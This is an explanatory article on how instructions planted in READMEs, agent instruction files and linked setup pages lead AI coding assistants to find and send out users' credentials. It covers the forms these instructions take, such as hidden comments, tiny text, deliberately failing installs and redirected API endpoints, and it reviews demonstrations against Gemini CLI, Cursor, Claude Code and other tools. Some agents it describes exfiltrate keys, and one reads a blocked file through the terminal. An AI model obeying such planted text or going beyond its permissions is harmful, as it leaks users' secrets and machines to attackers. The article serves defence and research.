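# Credential theft through README instructions aimed at AI install assistants

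## What install assistants do and which secrets they can reach

Credential theft through README instructions is an attack on people who let an AI agent install software for them. A README is the plain-text file at the top of a software project that describes the project and how to set it up. An install assistant is an AI agent asked to download, build or configure software, and it usually has a terminal, access to files and a network connection. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot can all do this work. The assistant acts on what it reads in the README, so whoever writes the README can influence some of what happens on the user's machine. An attacker can use it to make the assistant collect credentials (the passwords, tokens, keys and session cookies that let whoever holds them act as the account's owner) and send them off the machine, which security researchers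 call exfiltration.

The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer. In the threat model of *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker only has to publish a project with a malicious README or get an edit accepted into the documentation of a project that people already use.

### From one request to a running program

Suppose a developer types "clone this repository and get it running". Cloning means copying the project's files from a code host such as GitHub. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what follows as a loop with three phases that blend together: gather context, take action, verify results. A language model chooses each step, and a tool carries it out by opening or editing a file, running a command or searching the web. The tool's output goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

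For this request, the agent typically copies the repository and opens the README, probably along with the files that list the project's dependencies. From these it learns that the project needs, say, a particular version of Python, a database and a settings file containing an access key. It plans the installation and runs the first command, which fails because a system library is missing or the README is two years out of date. The agent reads the error message, looks for the cause, perhaps opens a troubleshooting page that the README links to, changes something and tries again. It stops when the program starts or the tests pass. The agent may take dozens of actions along the way, and the developer may have read almost none of the text that shaped them.

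Agents are good at this job because they retry, and developers want an assistant that keeps trying when the instructions are bad. Repo2Run, a 2025 agent for Python projects, diagnoses failures and rolls back changes that did not help. It built a working environment in 86.0% of cases, against 6.0% for pipreqs, which works out dependencies without running anything, according to the survey of earlier work in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026). EnConda-Bench, one of the benchmarks that *DeployBench* (2026) reviews, uses READMEs that contain realistic, deliberately added mistakes to measure how well agents diagnose and repair them.

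An attacker can exploit the same persistence. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, planted instructions in coding rule files and gave 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary programming tasks. One planted instruction was to find local cloud credentials. Without being told where to look, the assistant began by scanning the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home directory because the full scan was inefficient.

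### The agent has its user's permissions

Research systems for automatic setup typically run their commands in a container, as *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) describes. A container is a closed-off environment that normally holds none of the owner's personal files. A developer who starts an agent in a laptop terminal has no such separation unless something adds it. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* defines "computer use agents" as agents that act with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. Anthropic says Claude can do anything the user can do from the command line. By default, the operating system treats the agent's commands like the user's, because both run under the same account.

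An agent can reach secrets by two routes, and the first is the file system. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run on the host machine with the user's privileges, according to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to securing the tool. Turning on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach, does not by itself stop the agent from reading secrets stored in files. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* stated that, by default, sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory but can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories.

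The second route is the environment variable, a named value that a running program inherits from the program that started it. Developers often store secrets in environment variables to keep them out of their code. If a terminal session holds a cloud key, an agent started from that terminal inherits it, and so do the commands the agent runs, unless the agent filters what it passes on. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes Codex settings for starting with no inherited variables, keeping only a core set, and automatically filtering out variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. A filter on names can miss secrets, such as a database address that includes a password but is stored under a name with none of those words.

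An agent that runs on the vendor's servers can't reach the files on a user's laptop, but it may still be able to read environment variables. Anthropic warns that any command Claude runs in a Claude Code cloud session can read these variables. The sessions have no dedicated secrets store, and Anthropic advises users not to put credentials in the variables.

### What there is to steal

The table lists the credentials that commonly lie within an install assistant's reach on a developer's machine.

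| Credential | Usual place | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud keys (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | A settings folder in the home directory, or environment variables | Read stored data, rent machines at the owner's expense, delete services |
| Code-host token (GitHub, GitLab) | The saved login of a command-line tool | Copy private code and push changes under the owner's name |
| Package-registry token (npm, PyPI) | The package manager's settings file | Publish a poisoned version of the owner's packages to everyone who installs them |
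| SSH private key | A hidden folder in the home directory | Log in to every server and code host that accepts the key |
| `.env` file (a project's list of settings and secrets) | The project folder | Use whatever the listed secrets open, such as databases, payment services or paid AI models |
| Browser session cookie | The browser's profile folder | Enter websites as the user, often without a password or second login step |
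| The agent's own login | A file, or the operating system's keychain | Run the AI service on the user's account |

Some of these secrets are easier for a program to take than others. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex can keep its login in an ordinary file or in the system keychain. A keychain may ask the user before it releases anything. Browsers on many systems encrypt their cookies, and an SSH key may have a passphrase, but a `.env` file usually has no protection beyond the user's account.

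An automated build server, or CI/CD runner, tests, packages and publishes software whenever someone changes the code. It tends to hold the keys that matter most to an organisation: the token that publishes packages, the cloud key that deploys the product, and a code-host token for the current job. Often all of these are stored as environment variables. The server has no browser sessions and no personal home directory worth searching. Claude Code can run on these servers with nobody watching.

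Researchers can rarely measure how many secrets are stored on people's machines, but an attack in November 2025 gave them the data to do so. The second wave of Shai-Hulud, which spread through malicious npm packages, copied the secrets it found into GitHub repositories that it created with stolen tokens. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, analysed data from 6,943 compromised machines in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* and counted 33,185 unique secrets in 294,842 places. Deleting one copy of a secret achieves little, because each live secret appeared in an average of eight places on the same machine, across `.env` files, shell history, editor settings, cached tokens and build artifacts, according to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

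GitGuardian found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines and more than a hundred on 5%. Build servers made up 59% of the machines, and the sample consisted of victims of one attack, not randomly chosen developers. The figures are therefore a better guide to what a thief can find than to what a typical laptop contains.

### READMEs and agent instruction files

A README is written for people, to promote the project, explain it and help newcomers get started, and an agent reads it because the task calls for it. An agent instruction file is written for coding agents, whose software loads it automatically. The two common names are AGENTS.md, an open format, and CLAUDE.md, which belongs to Claude Code. The AGENTS.md site describes the format as "a README for agents", with build steps, tests and conventions that would clutter the README, and counts more than 60,000 open-source projects that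 use it. The format has grown quickly, as its first commit was in August 2025, according to the *AGENTS.md* page of the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now looks after it. The site also states that an agent will try to run the test commands listed in the file.

The instruction file has a better position than the README because it loads automatically. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session and inserts it as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions from the agent's maker. Text from the project therefore enters the session in the same form as the developer's own words. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md if it finds no CLAUDE.md. *Claude Code Memory*, a personal reference page, dates that version to 18 September 2026.

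When the developer in the example asks for the clone, the new project is not yet on the machine, so none of its instruction files can load at the start. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code also loads a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory once the agent reads another file there. Opening the cloned README can therefore also load an instruction file written by a stranger. A CLAUDE.md can also import the README, so the README's own text can load as instructions. Anthropic describes these files as context, not enforced configuration, so the model may still decline to follow them.

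### Installation pages written for agents

Some companies now write installation steps specifically for agents. In January 2026 Mintlify, which hosts documentation for software companies, proposed that projects publish a file named install.md. Mintlify's specification, *The /install.md file* (2026), calls for plain-language steps that an agent can adapt to the particular machine, and suggests that users give the file directly to an agent in place of a shell script. The format in Ryaboy's announcement, *install.md*, includes an objective, a test for when the job is done, a checklist and a direct order to the model: "Execute all the steps below autonomously." Mintlify automatically generated such files for the sites it hosts, including those of Cerebras, Firecrawl and LangChain.

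Ryaboy addressed the objection that the format is as risky as running an unread script from the internet. Ryaboy answered that people can read the file first, that agents can ask for approval at each step, and that malicious intent is harder to hide in natural language than in a script. The first two depend on users reading and checking, which is the work the format is meant to save them. The third is a claim about how well readers spot bad instructions, and the proposal included no test of it. Ryaboy conceded that users should take such files only from sources they trust.

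Mintlify deprecated the format on 21 January 2026, and Ryaboy cited low adoption. The company moved to skill.md, a file that combines installation and usage knowledge and that users can install into more than 20 coding agents. Developers still write instructions for agents. In an August 2026 copy of its installation page, Mintlify directs the agent to check whether the user is logged in and keep any existing session, and otherwise to log in or collect the user's name, company and email address for a new account. Mozilla.ai's *Installation* page for its tool cq describes an installer that adds an always-loaded instruction to the user's coding agent.

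Both pages are benign, but they make malicious instructions harder to recognize. Legitimate setup documents may now include steps for logging in, handling account details and changing the agent's standing instructions, so an attacker's request no longer stands out by its subject alone.

### Indirect prompt injection and ordinary malware

The technique is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker instead of its user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists documents, web pages, tickets, logs and tool outputs among the carriers of indirect injections. The idea goes back to 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues. According to a summary by Kao and colleagues, that work showed that instructions hidden in web pages and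 documents can hijack the conversation of an agent that processes them.

Greshake's group studied web content and browsing agents in sandboxed settings. An install assistant, by contrast, has a terminal, the user's files and a network connection, and it opens the README to find instructions. An order that would be out of place in a restaurant review is therefore expected in a setup guide.

This attack differs from an ordinary malicious package, whose code steals secrets from anyone who installs it, whether or not an AI is present, as Shai-Hulud's did. A poisoned README can consist entirely of written instructions, with no harmful code, and has no effect until a reader follows them.

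The two can also combine, as in an attack that NVIDIA researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They invented a Python library and first put a harmful command into a public bug report. A demonstration agent from Anthropic ran the command, but Cursor identified it as dangerous and refused to run it. The researchers then moved the harmful code into a package and proposed adding it to the library's dependencies. When asked to review the proposal, Cursor installed the dependencies to test it, and the package gave the researchers control of the machine.

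Only the bug report is a clear case of prompt injection. In the other attack, the agent ran the installation because it was quick to test, but a human reviewer who ran it by hand would also have had their machine compromised. A package scanner has some code to examine in that attack, but none in a README whose only harmful part is a polite request to back up a settings file to an outside address.

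## How a setup document leads an agent to hand over secrets

Someone who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the README, which often contains facts the agent can't easily find elsewhere. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) describes READMEs as trusted operational guidance that people use to install software and configure authentication. People rely on READMEs even when they are wrong. The README of youtube-dl, a video downloader, kept recommending an update command that did not work, while the maintainers posted working instructions in a separate issue thread.

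An agent that refused to act on READMEs would fail at its task, but the obedience that makes it useful also leads it to carry out harmful instructions. Kao and colleagues call this the Trusted Executor Dilemma and say that even restricting an agent's trust in documentation would impair its main function. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* says that agents also treat instruction files as trusted context by design.

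Human supervision does not necessarily correct for an agent's trust in documentation. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the researcher Alon Hertz as saying that agents take vendors' documentation as ground truth and that their human supervisors don't question it either.

### What the attacker controls

In Kao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker works only through text, by publishing a project or contributing a change, and can't control or watch the agent while it runs. To find victims for a new project, the attacker can promote it through package registries or developer forums. The attacker can also put the instruction on a page that a well-known library's documentation links to, either directly or through other pages.

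A contributed change may get little scrutiny. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) notes that projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically, and that build servers may then install the altered dependencies before anyone reviews them. An honest project can also include a third-party module that contains a malicious file. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and found at least one way for an outsider's instructions to reach each of them. All eight read rule files from the project folder, and seven passed the contents to the model without notifying the user.

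Kao and colleagues define the attacker's aim as finding the change to the document that gets the highest average score across the requests users might give the agent, weighted by how common they are. A request scores one if the agent carries out the attacker's chosen action after reading the altered document, and zero if it does not.

Because the score is an average, the text doesn't have to work on any particular user. The attacker writes it once, and every user who installs the project is another chance for it to work. The formula has no penalty for getting caught, although the researchers describe the theft as secret. An attacker who wanted the README to stay online for months might accept a lower score if it meant fewer warnings to users.

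### Five steps from text to theft

A successful theft has five steps:

1. The agent reads the document that contains the instruction.
2. It accepts the instruction as part of the installation.
3. The agent, or a program it starts, locates a secret.
4. The agent or program reads the secret.
5. The secret leaves the machine, for example in an upload, an email or the address of a web page.

If any step fails, the attacker gets nothing. The agent may never open the linked page, or may refuse the instruction. The machine may hold no credentials, or the agent's account may lack permission to read them. A network rule may also block the connection, as Kao and colleagues saw with OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent. The model complied fully, finding the target file and issuing the transfer, but no data left because the container blocked outbound traffic.

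Only the second step depends on how the model evaluates the instruction. Once the agent starts a malicious program, that program can carry out the remaining steps itself, and the secret may never enter the model's context.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the same danger in terms of what an agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending private data out, because language models follow instructions in whatever they read. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's document as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text), and it can't reliably rank instructions by where they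 came from.

Exposure to untrusted content makes the first two steps possible, since the agent reads the attacker's text and may accept it. Access to private data lets the agent find and read a secret, and external communication lets it send the secret out. Removing any one of these capabilities breaks the chain whatever the model decides, which is why Willison advises users to avoid the combination instead of relying on products that claim to detect attacks. Vendors fixed most of the earlier cases on his list by closing the channel that let data out.

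Odson and Morris (2026) point out in *Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README* that code editors with agents have all three capabilities. An installer can't easily do without two of them, because it has to read the project's documentation and usually needs a network connection to download packages. Access to private data is often the easiest to remove, because most installations don't need the credentials on the developer's machine.

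### Forms the instruction takes

The simplest form of the attack is an instruction to transfer a file for an ordinary reason, such as a backup, a sync with the team's shared folder or a diagnostic upload for the maintainers. A person skimming the page sees a routine step, but an agent that follows it copies a local file to an outside address. Kao and colleagues worded such transfers as orders, suggestions, team requests and company policy. Orders worked best, succeeding in about 84% of tests, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026). Some of the planted instructions also had the agent delete the uploaded copy or the command history afterwards. Setup mostly brings files onto a machine, so a step that sends a local file out is a warning sign and needs a good explanation. An installation also has no reason to erase a record of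 what it did.

An attacker can also write instructions that the model reads but people don't see. GitHub leaves out comments when it displays a README as a formatted page, but an agent usually reads the underlying file, which includes them. On a website, the text can be too small to see. In 2025 the security firm PromptArmor hid a passage in one-pixel type in an online integration guide. Willison reports that the passage led Gemini, working in Google's Antigravity code editor, to collect credentials and send them out through a browser. An instruction that is in the raw text but not visible on the displayed page is a sign of this attack.

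In other attacks, the harmful instructions are on a page that the README links to as, say, a full installation guide. The agent opens the page to find the remaining steps and treats them as part of the same job. Someone reviewing a contributed change may see only a new link, and whoever controls the page can rewrite it after the review. Kao and colleagues found that instructions two links away succeeded about 91% of the time in their tests. They suggest limiting agents to one level of links, but that would still let an agent open the first linked page. A required setup step on a site that the project's maintainers don't run is a reason for caution.

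Agents keep trying when an installation fails, so an attacker can build a project that fails on purpose and document the "fix". *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates this with a Python package that does not work until someone runs an initialisation command. Many legitimate packages do the same, and a person sees only a helpful error message. Claude Code ran the command as a routine repair. The command started a script that fetched harmful code from a record the attacker controlled and ran it.

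An error message alone may not mislead an agent. Bagmar and Saraf planted one that recommended an unrelated package, and none of the nine combinations of model and agent software they tested installed it. The agents noticed that the package appeared in neither the README's installation line nor the project's dependency list. In Hall and Engelbrecht's project, the setup notes and the error message recommended the same command, which may explain why the agent trusted it. The warning sign is a repair that does more than the fault requires, such as running downloaded code because a local settings file is missing.

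A README can also point to a script or package that collects the secrets, so the agent only has to run what looks like a normal installation line or a recommended script. In one test by Bagmar and Saraf, the README named an extra package source that the researchers controlled. When the agent imported the package to check that it worked, code inside it sent the names of the user's environment variables to a test server. The agent then reported a successful setup. In "Friendly Fire", a demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a README note recommended a script as a routine security check, and the script launched a hidden program.

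Signs of this form include an unfamiliar package source, a package name that differs from the real one by a hyphen, and a compiled program that nothing else in the project uses. These signs justify a closer look but don't prove an attack. Companies routinely add extra package sources, and Bagmar and Saraf's rough search found more than 5,500 public READMEs that mention one.

In the last form, the attacker redirects a secret that the agent already sends with every request. Claude Code attaches the user's login credential to its requests to Anthropic, and a setting determines which server receives them. Companies use this setting to route traffic through their own gateways. An attacker can write an instruction file that passes off a new address as a company gateway and has the agent save it, as researchers at Forever Security did in a test described in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents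 fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The attacker can also put a finished settings file in the project. The agent's software then applies the change without the model accepting any instruction, so this version is not prompt injection.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) found that a project's settings file could send the user's key to a stranger's server before the user had answered when Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by holding back all requests until the user answers. But Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the attack still worked in folders the user had already trusted. Claude Code extends trust from a parent folder to everything inside it and doesn't ask again when the settings change. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that developers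 see settings files as metadata and rarely review them as closely as code. The warning sign in these files is an address for the AI service that belongs to neither the vendor nor the user's employer.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up Tidemark, an imaginary program that draws tide charts. Its README lists four steps, of which only the third is malicious: install the dependencies, add a weather service key to a settings file, register the installation by sending that file to a support address, and start the program.

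The agent reads the list and plans four actions. Registration seems reasonable, since plenty of software registers itself and, according to the README, it helps the maintainers diagnose faults faster. To complete the settings file, the agent copies in the weather key from an environment variable. It sends the file to the support address and starts Tidemark, which displays a chart. The agent reports that it has installed and registered the program, and the developer gets on with other work.

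The agent had a legitimate reason to find and read the key, so a rule against touching credentials would have broken the installation. The harm came from where the agent then sent it. A more careful agent could have noticed that Tidemark draws charts without registration, and that registering a copy shouldn't require a secret. A machine that allowed connections only to the package registry and the weather service would have blocked the transfer even after the agent agreed to it.

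### Can models learn to judge which steps are necessary?

Kao and colleagues argue that the weakness follows from designing agents to obey instructions, so a vendor can't patch it like a bug. Willison's point about tokens supports this view. So does Odson and Morris's argument that many different wordings can lead a model to the same harmful act, which means that training a model against known attacks leaves others that still work.

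The reply is that a model doesn't need to identify who wrote an instruction if it can judge whether the installation needs it. Installing a tide chart doesn't require sharing the user's keys, whoever asks for them. Anthropic already relies on model judgement in Claude Code's auto mode, which runs commands that a classifier labels safe and stops for those it flags as risky. In 2026 Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans, which Willison takes as a sign that Anthropic is very confident in it.

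Experiments support the reply. Bagmar and Saraf tested four attacks that used untrusted package sources, and Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code caught them in all 40 runs. Before refusing one of them, it downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that the code searched for keys. The other eight combinations of model and agent software all missed at least some of these attacks. Such a wide spread would be hard to explain if obedience alone caused the weakness. Kao and colleagues found similar compliance across four model families, but those models dated from 2024 and 2025.

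A model that catches an attack in one tool may miss it in another. On one of the four attacks, the same Opus model caught all 10 attempts in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. OpenAI models never detected a hidden source until they were told to check package sources, which raised their detection rate to 93%. The same instructions did nothing to stop them from installing versions with known security flaws.

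Researchers wrote the Friendly Fire attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked Into* (2026). In some runs, the newer models detected that the hidden program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. The user had asked for security testing, and the README presented the script as part of that work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* identifies this framing as central to the attack. The model relied partly on the attacker's text to decide what the task required. The AI Now Institute concludes that no model update can fix the problem, but one attack on four models is not enough to establish that, and Claude Code had stopped a cruder planted instruction to delete a project's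 code.

Checking whether an installation step is necessary also fails to catch some attacks. Hall and Engelbrecht's package did require the dangerous command, because they had written it not to run otherwise, so a model that checked only for necessity would correctly conclude that the step was needed. It would also have to check what the step does with the user's secrets, which it can't always determine. If a README calls for a file transfer, the model can see both the file and the destination. But if a script fetches its instructions while it runs, the repository contains nothing harmful for even an excellent model to find. Better judgement should therefore help most against openly worded attacks and least against code that arrives later.

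Attackers can also revise a planted instruction until the agent follows it, as Odson and Morris describe. Anyone with a copy of the agent can do this in private before publishing. A model's score against a fixed set of attacks will therefore tend to overstate how well it resists a patient attacker. Willison considers a 95% catch rate a failing grade in web security. If a README reaches thousands of machines, the attacker loses nothing when agents refuse 19 times in 20, unless an agent that refuses also warns its user and the user reports the project.

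## Demonstrations on commercial coding tools

Security researchers have carried out this attack on several commercial coding tools. Tracebit, a security company, attacked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, in June 2025. A month later, in *How Hidden Prompt Injections Can Hijack AI Code Assistants Like Cursor*, Schulz, Yeung and Bonner (2025) described two attacks they had developed at the security company HiddenLayer. The 2026 attacks on Cursor (Odson and Morris) and Claude Code (Hall and Engelbrecht) both came from 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that runs a bug bounty for security flaws in AI systems.

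| Product | What the user asked for | Where the instruction was | What the attacker got | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, June 2025 | A description of the project | README, inside a long licence text | All environment variables | Version 0.1.14, 25 July 2025 |
| Cursor, July 2025 | Clone the project and help set it up | README, in a comment that GitHub doesn't display | An OpenAI API key | Version 1.3, 29 July 2025 |
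| Cursor, July 2025 | A summary of the README | README, in plain view | A private SSH key | Version 1.3, but a later record lists the same leak up to 1.6 |
| Cursor, May 2026 | The user gave it a link to the project | README, as steps for fixing an error | An API key from the environment variables | None reported |
| Claude Code, June 2026 | Get the cloned project running | Setup notes and an error message | Remote control of the machine | None reported |

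### Gemini CLI

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, and Tracebit reported its attack two days later. The malicious project had two files: a harmless Python script and a README containing the full text of the GNU General Public License, a very common software licence. Tracebit hid the instruction inside the licence. An experienced engineer recognises the licence from its first few words and stops reading, but the model reads all of it.

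The user's request, "Tell me about this repo", didn't involve installing anything. Developers often ask an agent to explain an unfamiliar project before deciding whether to use it. Tracebit gives the example of code submitted by a job candidate. A careful user could therefore lose secrets by asking about a project before installing it.

Gemini CLI first asked for permission to search the README for setup instructions. Tracebit assumed that the user would allow that search command for the rest of the session, as many people would. The agent then sent every environment variable to Tracebit's server, and nothing on the screen showed this. The attack relied on flaws in how Gemini CLI displayed commands and checked them against the user's approvals. A victim would have struggled to discover the theft afterwards, because the tool's local logs seemed to contain the user's prompts but not the agent's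 actions.

Google first gave the report a low severity rating, raised it sharply on 23 July and released a fix two days later. During that month, several other people independently found at least the flaw in command checking, so a criminal could have found it too. When Tracebit tried the same README on the fixed version, the agent still attempted the theft, but Gemini CLI displayed the command and asked for approval. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* also reports this change.

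Google replied to Tracebit that its security model centres on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing", that Gemini CLI works with several sandboxes, and that anyone who goes without one sees a red warning throughout the session. Tracebit had run its demonstration without a sandbox and with the warning on screen, but that was the default after installation, so users who keep the default see the same warning whether or not a project is dangerous.

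Tracebit also examined OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude and wrote that they "do not appear to be vulnerable". Both tools checked commands more carefully, and their models seemed to resist the injected text better. Tracebit doesn't say how many times it tried, and the finding covers one type of attack on mid-2025 versions.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the instruction in this case was in GEMINI.md, Gemini CLI's own agent instruction file, but Tracebit and SC Media both say it was in the README. Tracebit chose the README because the agent was very likely to read it.

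### Cursor in 2025

In the first attack by Schulz and colleagues, a developer looks at a project on GitHub, sees ordinary setup steps and asks Cursor to clone the project and help set it up. Cursor reads a hidden comment in the README that tells it to search the workspace for keys. It finds an OpenAI key and sends it to the researchers' server without asking for permission.

The user had made this easier by turning on Auto-Run, a mode in which Cursor runs terminal commands without asking. The mode was off by default, and Cursor showed a disclaimer to anyone who enabled it. The user had also put the program that sent the key on Cursor's list of forbidden commands, but the attack relied on a flaw in how Cursor enforced that list. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), the entry for this flaw in the public catalogue of security flaws, confirms that only users who had changed the default were exposed.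 An assessment attached to the entry on 4 August 2025, only days after the disclosure, lists no known exploitation.

The second attack worked with Auto-Run off. Cursor required approval for terminal commands but not for most of its built-in tools, since each seemed harmless by itself. Instructions in the README made the agent read the user's private SSH key with the file-reading tool and then send it out through the diagram tool, which could contact outside servers. Schulz and colleagues left these instructions in plain view. A user who had kept the default settings and asked only for a summary could have a key stolen that gives access to other machines.

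According to Schulz and colleagues, Cursor responded quickly and patched both problems in version 1.3. The Hacker News reports that Cursor also replaced its list of forbidden commands with an allowlist of commands that may run without asking the user.

Debian's *CVE-2025-54132* lists the diagram leak as fixed in Cursor 1.3, but in October 2025 MITRE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) described the same leak in version 1.6 and earlier. The new allowlist also had a flaw. According to HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), the company contacted Cursor about it on 29 July, the day version 1.3 came out, and Cursor's fix was confirmed on 5 November.

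In response to that report, Cursor described the allowlist as "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox, which at the time existed only for macOS. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-54131* lists another allowlist flaw in Cursor versions before 2.3, published in January 2026, and a sandbox escape in versions before 3.0, published in June 2026.

### Cursor in 2026

Odson and Morris needed even less from the user, who only gave Cursor a link to a public project. The README presented its instructions as a way to fix an error. Cursor listed the environment variables on a Windows machine, found an API key and opened a web page with the key in its address, so the attacker's server recorded it. The page opened in the user's own browser, where an attentive person might have noticed it.

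This attack worked only if the user had already allowed a broad type of command that covered nearly anything the agent did next. Odson and Morris argue that a large share of users have probably done so, because people tire of approving routine commands one at a time. That is plausible, but they offer no survey or usage data to support it.

They report that Cursor has not replied or released a fix, and they say there is no single bug to patch. Cursor could still have blocked this version of the attack by narrowing what one approval covers, even if the model remained just as easy to persuade.

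### Claude Code in 2026

In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration with the package that does not work until someone initialises it, the developer copied the project's link and asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent's repair fetched a harmful command that gave the researchers an interactive terminal on the developer's machine, which goes further than stealing one key. The developer saw only two routine messages, that the platform was initialising and that the environment was ready.

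The agent read no request for credentials, but an attacker with remote control of the machine can still reach them, because the attacker can do whatever the developer's account can do. Hall and Engelbrecht list keys for Anthropic, Amazon and GitHub among the secrets within reach, and add that an attacker could install a way back in before disconnecting. They demonstrated control of the machine but did not describe the theft of a particular key.

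The harmful command was never in the repository, so the attacker could change it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history. But Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they write that no scanner would ever catch the attack, because the script that fetched and ran the command was in the repository. A setup script that runs whatever an outside server returns is suspicious even if the response is harmless.

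A person who followed the same setup notes by hand without reading the script would also have lost control of the machine. Hall and Engelbrecht don't specify the permission settings, so it's unclear how much the developer could have done to prevent this.

Neither the researchers nor SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports a response from Anthropic. The researchers propose that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes the attack as a proof of concept and relays their advice that developers treat setup instructions from unfamiliar projects as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends.

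### Snowflake, Antigravity and the vendors' responses

The same method has worked on less widely known tools, such as Cortex Code, a coding agent from Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for businesses. In PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, a user turns on the tool's sandbox and asks for help with an open-source project found online. An instruction at the bottom of the README leads the agent to download and run a script. The script finds the login tokens that Cortex Code has saved and uses them to copy and then delete the tables in the user's Snowflake database. The attack relied on flaws in both the approval check and the sandbox.

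PromptArmor reported the problem on 5 February 2026, three days after the product's release, and Snowflake fixed it on 28 February in version 1.0.25. GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-6442*, credits PromptArmor with the discovery.

In one run, Cortex Code split the work among several agents. The main agent warned the user about a malicious command and advised against running it, but a helper agent had already run it, and that information never reached the main agent. A user who read the warning would have believed the danger was over. Anyone who measures how often agents warn users therefore also needs to check whether the warnings came before the commands ran.

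PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* gives further details of the attack through an online integration guide. The user had asked for help adding an Oracle feature to an application, and the attacker obtained Amazon cloud credentials from a `.env` file. Antigravity's default settings barred its file-reading tool from that file. The planted text had asked for the credentials, and the agent worked out on its own that it could read the file through the terminal.

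PromptArmor did not report this attack to Google. Antigravity warns new users that data may leak, and PromptArmor concluded from this that Google already knew about the risk. PromptArmor considered the warning inadequate because Antigravity encourages people to run several agents at once in the background, where nobody watches each step.

In these cases, Google, Cursor and Snowflake released fixes when researchers identified a defect in the tool's own code. Attacks that needed only broad permissions and a model that followed the planted instructions were handled differently. The AI Now Institute found that its demonstration, in which a README led Claude Code and Codex to run a planted program, fell outside the security disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. It contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce the result. The lack of an announced fix doesn't prove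 that nothing changed, since a company may retrain a model against an attack without saying so.

### What the demonstrations can establish

One successful demonstration proves that a README could be used to reach a secret in a particular version of a tool with particular settings, even if attempts on other products fail. It is also enough for a vendor to act on, as the fixes to Gemini CLI and Cursor show.

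Most of the researchers sell products that the attack makes more attractive. Tracebit sells canary credentials, which are decoy secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Schulz and colleagues end with a demonstration of HiddenLayer's own detection product, and both 0DIN articles advertise 0DIN's scanner. PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI products that companies buy, and Snowflake later hired it to test features before release. The AI Now Institute is a policy institute, but it also has an interest in the result, since it used its demonstration to argue against deploying AI rapidly in cyber defence.

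These interests are a reason to discount the more dramatic wording, but they don't mean the attacks were invented. Google, Cursor and Snowflake each accepted the reports and changed their software, which is better confirmation than press coverage. The two 0DIN attacks have no such confirmation, and the news articles on the Claude Code attack repeat 0DIN's account without describing an independent test. The AI Now Institute published its files, with a harmless program in place of the malicious one, so that others could repeat the experiment.

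Demonstrations are weak evidence of how often an attack succeeds. PromptArmor is unusual in estimating a success rate, about 50% for Cortex Code, but it does not report the number of attempts. Tracebit describes its attack as consistent, and the AI Now Institute says it repeated its own "numerous times, with success", but neither gives a count. Researchers, like attackers, can revise an instruction until it works, and then publish that version. They rarely report the failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

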